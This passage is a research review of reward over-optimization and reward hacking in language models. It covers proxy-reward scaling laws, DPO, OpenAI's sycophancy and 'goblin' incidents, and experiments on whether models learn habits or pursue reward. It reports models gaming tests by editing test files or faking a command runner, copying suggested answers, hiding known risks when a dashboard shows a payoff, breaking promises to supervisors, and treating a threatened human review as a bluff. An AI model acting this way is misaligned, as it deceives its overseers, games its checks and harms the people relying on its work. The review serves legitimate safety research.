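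The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

The example in the table uses invented coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

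| d | KL distance (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.69 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 7.4 | 55 | out of reach | 1.11 (peak) |
| 20.1 | 403 | out of reach | 0 |

Best-of-n peaks here at about 150 answers, and the gain would disappear at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has to move much further in KL distance for a similar effect, as Gao and colleagues also found. They conclude that KL distance is a poor way to compare the two methods. A model can also change in ways that the reward model ignores, which adds distance without adding reward.

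The proxy stays fixed along each of these curves. An answer that scores 0.9 at the start of training still scores 0.9 at the end, so a change in the rewards can't explain why the model's behaviour changes.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. The formula for the peak has β inside an exponential, so a small change in β has a large effect. In the example above, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 15.6 and raises it from 1.1 to 1.9. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

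Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, whatever the size of the KL penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, but more recent work largely supports their results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. As they increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew as a constant plus a multiple of the square root of log M. This growth is slow, since multiplying the comparisons by 500 raises the square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. Their theory also implies that the useful KL distance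 grows with log M, and that going much beyond it risks over-optimization. They didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply there.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and found that the gold reward mostly plateaued instead of collapsing. After 600 steps, 41 to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no counterpart in gold reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with tighter penalties. Gao and colleagues' account would predict a plateau if the penalty stops the policy near the top of the gold reward curve.

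Developers can also replace the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each round, should add βd log k to the final gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimization, though each round helped less than the last. Replacing the reward model changes more than optimization strength, because the new model may give low scores to answers that the old one overrated.

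### Quality can fall without an exploit

Selecting on random error can also make the gold score fall, so a falling score alone does not show that the model has discovered a trick.

Suppose the proxy score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Gao and colleagues' formula then implies that an answer scoring 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better in true quality. True quality rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls, so they conclude that the decline they observed must come from a different kind of noise or from the reward model failing on answers unlike those it was trained on. They think the reward model's failure is mainly responsible.

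A different kind of noise would come from a reward model that scores answers perfectly, except that it gives an enormous score to one answer in a thousand, chosen at random. The table shows the average true quality of the answer that best-of-n selects, in standard deviations above the average answer.

| Answers sampled | True quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.27 |
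| 1,000 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 |

A sample of 10,000 answers almost certainly includes an overrated one, whose quality is no better than average. The curve rises and falls as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, even though the overrated answers share no feature that could be called an exploit.

One of their examples looks a bit like this. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy selected "A sponge" (gold score 0.48). With 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000, an answer about potholes (0.55). These answers share no obvious strategy.

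An imperfect reward model doesn't guarantee a decline either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same amount to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so selection works perfectly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that a proxy that correctly ranks only the top 10% of answers does almost as well as a perfect one at moderate KL distances, however badly it grades the rest. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a class of methods including best-of-n, true reward can change direction at most once as optimization increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

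Quality can fall even without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train directly on human comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. As the models moved further from their starting point, the quality of their summaries, as judged by GPT-4, generally rose and then fell. With loose limits on KL distance, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well.

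Rafailov and colleagues say the problem arises because the comparisons don't determine how likely an unrated answer should be. Suppose one person prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. DPO's training objective only requires A and B to be equally likely, so a model that gives each half of the probability does as well as one that always answers C. In a toy problem, all three methods moved probability to answers outside the data. If C is a bad answer, quality falls even though no comparison favoured C, so this kind of decline doesn't follow an incentive.

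### When there is an exploit

Reinforcement learning is probably less prone than best-of-n to selecting isolated errors. Its updates change weights that affect many answers, so an error is easier to reinforce if many answers share it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of error in a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. Their model cited features, such as the user's role, to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A second program worked out which features had really determined the decision.

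One proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing more features could raise the score but never lower it. After 150 training steps, the proxy score was 0.940, while the true score had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing around eight features when three were enough. Training on the exact reward for the same number of steps raised the true score to 0.871 on average. Random errors in detecting the cited features slowed learning but did not cause padding.

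*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an even clearer exploit. A small model solved arithmetic problems that came with suggested answers, 30% of which were correct. Training on the proxy reward alone raised that reward to 0.959, while accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%. By then the model copied the suggestion 99.7% of the time.

In both cases, the researchers could identify the behaviour that raised the proxy and measure how often the model did it, which is much better evidence of an exploit than a falling curve.

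More training can also increase a model's use of existing exploits without producing new ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a language model grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly credited. With a weak grader, the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The kinds of mistake the graders made hardly changed over training, and included giving full credit for half-met criteria and for points that the answer only implied.

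Greater capability can have the same effect as longer training, sometimes suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. In the traffic task, the researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so highway traffic kept moving but the car's passengers never arrived.

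Five of the nine rewards led to a drop in true reward, and in four of these the drop came abruptly as the network grew. The reward was the same for every network size, so in Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to block the ramp was always present, but only the larger networks pursued it. A developer who sees no failure in a small model therefore can't conclude that the reward is sound. However, the larger networks also had abilities that the smaller ones lacked, and Pan and colleagues found that larger agents sometimes also did better on the true reward.

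### Optimization strength is not the payoff

Stronger optimization produces a model that maximizes a payoff more fully, but it doesn't change the payoff. Stronger optimization is easy to confuse with a larger payoff gap because, by the KL formula, halving the penalty has the same effect as doubling the gap.

But halving the penalty does this to every gap at once. A padded answer gains more of an advantage over a concise one, and so does a correct answer over a wrong one. Raising only the reward for padding would leave the correct answer's advantage unchanged. Varying the optimization strength is therefore a less direct test of incentives. It can't show which part of the reward is responsible for a failure, or whether removing that part would eliminate the failure.

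Results from stronger optimization against a reward model provide some evidence that failures follow incentives. If an exploit becomes more common under stronger optimization, it probably earns more reward than the alternatives, because an exploit that earns less should fade. But longer training also gives any damage it does more time to accumulate, and even training on random rewards can change a model's behaviour. Incentives and accumulated damage therefore both predict an exploit rate that rises with the number of training steps.

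The more informative comparison keeps the optimization strength fixed and changes the reward model. Wang and colleagues compared two proxy reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both learned from the same pool of comparisons and predicted the gold model's preferences with 79.8% accuracy. But the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, while the Llama proxy favored displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. They then asked the models trained against each proxy ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, towns and novels that don't exist.

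| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before training) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none (before training) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The same starting model learned to make things up or to avoid answering, depending on which reward model it trained against. In each case, the reward model scored the failure that became more common more highly. Sycophancy, by contrast, barely changed over training. Both proxy reward models gave about the same score to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion as to answers that didn't, although the gold score was much lower for those that did.

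This is good evidence that these failures follow the training reward, though the two proxies differ in more than the behaviours Wang and colleagues measured. The Llama proxy's preference for avoiding the question was also clear only in answers from trained policies. It scored invented details and honest uncertainty about equally in the answers the Qwen policy gave before training.

### Two changes of reward at OpenAI

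Developers of commercial models change rewards too, but rarely one at a time. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

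This explanation is plausible and fits the incentive account. It would also explain why the problem got through testing, since the trial users whose approval helped persuade OpenAI to launch the update may also have liked agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed.

OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and then went back to the previous version of GPT-4o. This reversal doesn't show what role the ratings played, because the previous version had never gone through the update, and restoring it would have fixed the problem whichever change had caused it. To test their role, OpenAI would have had to repeat the update without the ratings.

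After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and later models used it even more. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. These conversations made up 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or almost 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The personality's prompt, which asked for playful language, could explain this difference, but the reward used to train the personality also tended to favour such words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problems. If the words had no effect on the reward, this should happen in only about half of the datasets.

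In this case OpenAI measured the incentive itself, which it did not report doing for sycophancy. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. It suggests that reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped spread the habit. A test that looks for a failure only where it is rewarded would therefore miss some of the reward's likely effects.

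The decline in goblin mentions is weaker evidence than the rise. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this only removed the prompt that triggered the habit and did not change the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data, so an improvement could come from either change. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor despite never having had the Nerdy personality. The example answers in its training data contained many goblins, so removing the reward alone might not have been enough. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same filtered data, using the Nerdy reward for only one.

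## Does training teach a habit or the pursuit of reward?

The word "goblin" became more common even in ChatGPT conversations where it earned no reward, which looks like a habit. A model that mentioned goblins because it had inferred that its grader rewarded them would have had no reason to do so there.

An exploit rate that rises with its training reward also has two possible explanations. On the *habit* reading, reward strengthened a tendency to produce the exploit in certain situations, and the tendency no longer depends on any payoff. On the *pursuit* reading, the model learned to work out what its grader rewards and do it, which makes it reward-seeking. (This is narrower than the way Krueger and colleagues use the word "pursue", which covers any learner that performs the rewarded behaviour, for whatever reason.)

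### The case for habit

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made the classic argument for the habit reading in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner for the point that a model can reliably take high-reward actions without any internal concept of reward.

The argument is that reward only adjusts the model's weights, which strengthens whatever internal process produced the answer, even one that doesn't refer to a grader. Similarly, evolution favoured moths that left many descendants, but a moth can find a mate without any concept of descendants.

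Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known video game example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

A fixed rule is also enough for many exploits. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same researchers point out that a model could learn to mark every difficult test to be skipped without reasoning about how its work is scored. If this exploit works on every problem, a model that also reasoned about the grader would get no more reward.

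### The case for pursuit

This argument is weaker when training is more varied. If each environment has a different loophole, the model needs either a long list of rules or a general method for finding out what the grader accepts. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives two reasons to expect the general method. First, a goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than a rule for one kind of task. Second, pursuing reward requires no reasoning beyond what helps the model get reward in training. A scheming model, by contrast, seeks reward only as a means to some long-term goal, so it has to keep checking that seeking reward is still the best plan. If it always is during training, the checking never changes what the model does and may fade away.

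Redwood Research uses the term *fitness-seeker* for an AI that aims to be selected by training, or aims at something that leads very directly to selection. A reward-seeker in the usual sense wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward. Another fitness-seeker might care only about how strongly training reinforces its current action, which is the same goal when the only reward comes at the end of the episode. An influence-seeker wants its own tendencies to survive into the deployed model, and would give up reward for that.

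The essay also allows for a patchwork of narrower motives that together happen to earn high reward. A large enough collection of habits would fit this description. In training, an ideal patchwork would behave almost exactly like a fitness-seeker, so reward alone can't determine which one develops.

Some evidence suggests that current models represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to reveal reward-seeking on two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts. The paper also reports Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. A model that had only learned habits, with no notion of a grader, should not have lost reward this way.

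### What happens when the payoff moves

The two readings predict different behaviour only under some conditions.

| Change after the model has learned the exploit | If it is a habit | If the model pursues reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues, but the exploit earns nothing | The exploit fades | The exploit fades |
| Training has ended, and developers fix the grader without telling the model | The exploit continues | The exploit continues |
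| Training has ended, and the model comes to believe that the exploit no longer pays | The exploit continues | The exploit stops |
| Training has ended, and the model comes to believe that something else pays more | The exploit continues | The model switches |

The runs in which Beigi and colleagues switched the reward belong in the first row, so they can't distinguish between the two readings. Experiments like those in the last two rows can, if the model believes what it learns about the new payoff.

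Even then, a fitness-seeker might not react to being told that nobody is scoring its answer. Redwood Research argues that training could favour models that always act as though they are in training, whatever the evidence, because a model that stopped pursuing reward whenever it thought it was deployed would lose reward each time it was wrong.

The essay also discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its training inside a sealed environment. In theory, a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even though this would reveal its motives, while an influence-seeker would decline in order to avoid detection. But any model might doubt the offer was real.

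### A payoff on a dashboard

Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, trained models with a visible payoff and then moved the payoff. Their artificial environment, MoneyWorld, consists of small workplace decisions, sometimes accompanied by a dashboard showing the kind of information a business agent might see, such as a balance or sales figures. The design details and most of the numbers below come from *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), an AI-generated podcast episode about the paper, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

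For each decision, the model received a role, a task, a situation and a menu of actions in plain English. Every action had a monetary value, which served as the training reward, and a true quality, which the researchers used only for measurement. The actions that earned the most money had low true quality.

In the first version of MoneyWorld, the wording of the actions revealed which one paid best. Che and Wu trained one copy of the model with the dashboard visible, one with it hidden, and one with random information on it. All three learned to favor actions that made money, and true quality fell from about 8.5 to 3. Editing the displayed balance after training had essentially no effect on their choices. This held for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

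In the second version, the kind of action that earned the most reward changed from episode to episode. It might be the fastest action or the one that most appeased the user, and only the dashboard showed which. The action that matched the dashboard earned a reward of about 14. An honest action that fixed the underlying problem earned about 4, and guessing among the other actions earned less than 3 on average.

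These payoffs determine how much a model can gain by reading the dashboard:

value of reading = best average reward with the dashboard − best average reward without it.

A model that reads the dashboard can earn a reward of 14 every time. Without reading it, the best policy is to act honestly and earn 4, so reading adds about 10. In the first version of MoneyWorld, reading added nothing because the model could already tell which action earned the most reward, so training could not favour reading.

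This time the copies behaved differently. The one trained with a visible dashboard took the action matching the dashboard in 97 to 100% of decisions in lines of work it had not trained on. When Che and Wu rewrote the dashboard, its choice changed to match. When they hid the dashboard, it pursued money only about 10% of the time and otherwise acted honestly. The copies trained with a hidden or random dashboard acted honestly throughout. In intermediate versions, the first copy pursued money more often when the dashboard revealed more about which action paid.

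The learned response also carried over to safety decisions. Che and Wu trained a model only on money tasks in areas such as tutoring and sales, then gave it decisions in areas such as healthcare triage and hiring. Before training, it always took the safe action. Afterwards, it took an unsafe one, such as hiding a known risk, every time the dashboard showed a payoff for doing so. With the dashboard hidden, it took the safe action every time, but the unsafe behaviour returned as soon as the dashboard did. Hiding the payoff had therefore suppressed the learned response without removing it.

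In a stricter test, the safe action kept its normal pay while one unsafe action paid about three times as much. The money-trained model switched to the unsafe action in all three runs when the dashboard showed the higher pay, and in none of three when the dashboard hid it. Without money training, the model switched in one or two of three runs when the higher pay was shown. By the end of each run, the model chose the unsafe action either always or never, depending on whether it had happened to try it. The models were evidently still learning during this test, so the results show how readily they adopt a displayed exploit, not how a model would respond to one after training had ended.

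The near-perfect rates on ordinary tasks also come from an unusual form of training that scored every available action. When training scored only the action the model chose, as reinforcement learning normally does, the rate on new kinds of work fell to 77–83%. The safety result appeared in several model families, but one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no effect until the researchers made its choices more random. All the decisions were single multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be in an agent that works for hours.

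MoneyWorld rules out a simple habit of taking particular actions, but a model could still have learned a more flexible habit of finding the target on the dashboard and picking the matching action. Such a model would follow the payoff wherever the dashboard put it, without any wider tendency to pursue money or please graders. One way to check is to present the payoff in other forms.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an experiment of this kind with o3. A user asks for an odd or an even number, but metadata indicates that the grader rewards the opposite. A late training checkpoint followed the metadata more often than an earlier one. Over training, the model also became more likely to follow it when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when the name suggested something bad, such as "cost" or "loss". The model was therefore not simply obeying any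 metadata it found. By the end of training, it would even decode a hint written in a deliberately obscure programming language. The released version of o3, which had also had safety training, followed the metadata less often than the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint sometimes followed the metadata even when the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

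### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Stakes stated in a prompt are hard to interpret when the model suspects they aren't real. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, give two reasons for not relying on prompts. The preferences they wanted to describe were false and often implausible, so a model would probably not believe a prompt that stated them. A capable model might also recognize the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one of their examples, a model followed the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. A strongly reward-seeking model can therefore appear indifferent to a stated reward.

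They instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages written as though some claim were true. The documents described the coding style (single or double quotation marks, for example) supposedly favored by the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The documents never described how AI models behave, because a model could imitate the description.

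Instilling a single belief was not enough to show whether a model was trying to satisfy its grader. Suppose a model reads that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts using them. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began using comprehensions.

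The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority and fine-tuned two copies of the model on opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the other authority prefers them.

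If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A negative gap means the model follows the other authority.

To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect that its training was too weak to overcome a preference the original model already had.

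They also tested two models that Redwood Research had independently trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to reward hack by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the grader gap for comprehensions from 33 points to 86, averaged over the three rival authorities. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which matched Redwood Research's impression that the training had affected Kimi less strongly.

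These results are evidence against a pure habit, because a model that has only learned to edit test files shouldn't change how it builds lists after reading about a grader's preferences. But a model could adapt its style to please a grader and still edit tests out of habit. The documents changed what the models believed about the reward for coding style, not about the reward for editing tests, and the reward hackers still tended to cheat after the fine-tuning.

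### The grader gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average gap in the grader's favour grew over training, whichever authority was set against the grader. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some other tasks.

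They used the same method to set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its work. One copy had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Grader gap | Increase in the odds |
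|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 24% | 40% | 16 points | 2.1 times |
| Late | 9% | 87% | 78 points | 68 times |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the fine-tuning, so the documents about task completion probably added little to what it already assumed. The large effect came from the claim that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring that it finish the task. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

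Fine-tuning on documents can change more than a model's beliefs about its grader. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, can make reward hacking more or less common. Comparing two copies of a model trained on opposite claims should cancel side effects common to both sets of documents. Other differences between the documents could still bias a single measurement, but Højmark and colleagues used the same documents at every checkpoint, so these differences can't easily explain why the gap grew.

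The evidence also comes from one training run of one model. A small gap would be hard to interpret because the models sometimes failed to recall the documents during more complex tasks, and the researchers had to revise their method many times before it gave reliable results.

### A toolkit of exploits

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, also trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to reward hack, but drew a more limited conclusion about what the models had learned. They used a wide range of exploitable coding environments and never told the models that exploits existed. They designed one set of problems so that no single trick would work on all of them, hoping to make the models reason about each one.

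The models learned many exploits. When a problem asked for a compression algorithm, they sometimes saved the original data to a file and returned a short string as the "compressed" version. They also found that they could pass every test by replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. The designers had missed this exploit, but it did not become the models' main one. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating.

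In environments they had not trained on, both models tried to cheat much more often than the originals, but the increase was uneven. They often gave up after trying the first exploit they thought of, and they sometimes misunderstood what would earn reward. In a maze environment, a model could find the program that calculated its reward by searching the file system. It usually did not look very hard, but the few times it found the program, it exploited it successfully.

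Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive for reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be gamed. They conclude that the models learned a set of exploits and "some light drive" to use them instead of attempting the tasks honestly. They also note other possible explanations for the uneven transfer. The models may not have been capable enough to find the unfamiliar exploits, nearly all the training tasks involved software, and a slight penalty for long answers may have discouraged exploration.

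A difference between the experiments helps reconcile this conclusion with the grader gap. Højmark and colleagues gave the models a belief about what the grader would reward, and earning that reward took only a small change of style. Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to discover what was rewarded and then find a way to get it. In a number-guessing environment, both models took the highest-reward action when they found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. Reward hacking may have taught these models to act on a reward once they know about it, without making them work hard to discover one.

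The difference between GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 in EleutherAI's tests suggests that the balance between habit and the pursuit of reward may also depend on the starting model.

### How training affects a prompt test

In MoneyWorld, the only copies of the model that responded to a rewritten dashboard were those that had earned more reward by reading the dashboard during training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with a changing penalty in its prompt, but the model had little to gain from reading the penalty and responded to it only weakly. The result of a test that states the stakes in a prompt therefore depends on whether earlier training rewarded the model for using that kind of information.

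The training setup helps explain why some models cheat just as often when a prompt threatens a penalty. In many coding experiments, the exploit earned the same reward on every problem, and the prompt never mentioned that reward. Paying attention to payoffs described in the prompt did not increase the model's reward, so training did not reinforce it.

A strong response to a prompt is also ambiguous on its own, because the model may have responded the same way before it learned the exploit. Running the same prompt test on several checkpoints would show whether the response grew during training, as it did in o3. Comparing copies trained with and without a visible payoff, as Che and Wu did, would help show why it grew.

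Training can also remove a model's sensitivity to a prompt. Partway through one run, Yudelson and Ivanov added an instruction that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms, but kept rewarding the hacking. The exploit rate dropped at first and then recovered, and the model's reasoning never mentioned the instruction. A prompt test would have shown that the instruction worked just after the change but made almost no difference slightly later.

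## How can an effect of the payoff be told from other effects of training?

Training also changes models in ways that nobody rewarded. If an exploit becomes more common after a researcher raises its reward, the increase could come from the reward or from another effect of training. Unrewarded changes show how large those other effects can be.

### Random rewards change behaviour

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded its answers at random, so correct answers earned no more on average than wrong ones. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when training rewarded correct answers. Before training, 65% of its answers worked through the problem in Python code, which it could not run, and during training this share reached 95.6%. The model got 61%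 of its code-style answers right, far more than its answers in ordinary language, so the change of style probably explains much of the gain.

The payoff gap for writing code was zero on average throughout. Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a reward. Probabilities from 0.1% to 70% all produced gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. A probability of zero changed nothing, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of equal rewards. A researcher who compared only "no reward" with "some reward" would conclude that reward caused the change, even though the change did not depend on which answers were rewarded.

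In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm stops reinforcing a token (a word or piece of a word) once its probability has risen by a set fraction, such as 20%, since the model wrote the current batch of answers. A token that starts at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, while one that starts at 85% cannot reach it. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens than on common ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tended to do.

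Other researchers dispute this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in the same model. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also saw gains in two stronger models outside the Qwen-Math family. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that Qwen had memorized the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that several papers of this kind reported lower starting scores than standard evaluations of the same models, so part of the gain may come from learning the answer format.

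Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. With another set, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The effect of random rewards therefore depends on the starting model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, consider the cause of these gains an open question.

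For a test of incentives, the size of the effect of random rewards matters more than its cause. Random rewards made code more common in Qwen's output, but they made exploits rarer in Beigi and colleagues' coding runs. Researchers measuring how much training by itself changes an exploit rate should therefore include runs with random rewards from the same starting model.

### The agent that ran past the coin

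*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of looking for a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the right end of the level, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

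Training had rewarded running right and collecting coins equally, because the two always went together, and it had never rewarded skipping coins. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

Ignoring the coin would have lost the agent very little reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent that only made random rightward moves still got the coin in 55.5% of levels. If running right misses the coin in the other 44.5%, and 2% of levels have a random coin, ignoring the coin loses about 0.09 points per level, or less than 1% of the reward. The unusual levels may have helped for another reason, since only in them could the agent learn that the coin and the end of the level were different things. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports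 that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over just the last fifth of the level. A similar experiment with cheese in a maze needed more variety, as the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

The failure faded once training penalized it, even though no reward had ever favoured it. So if an exploit disappears under a penalty, that doesn't show that reward produced it.

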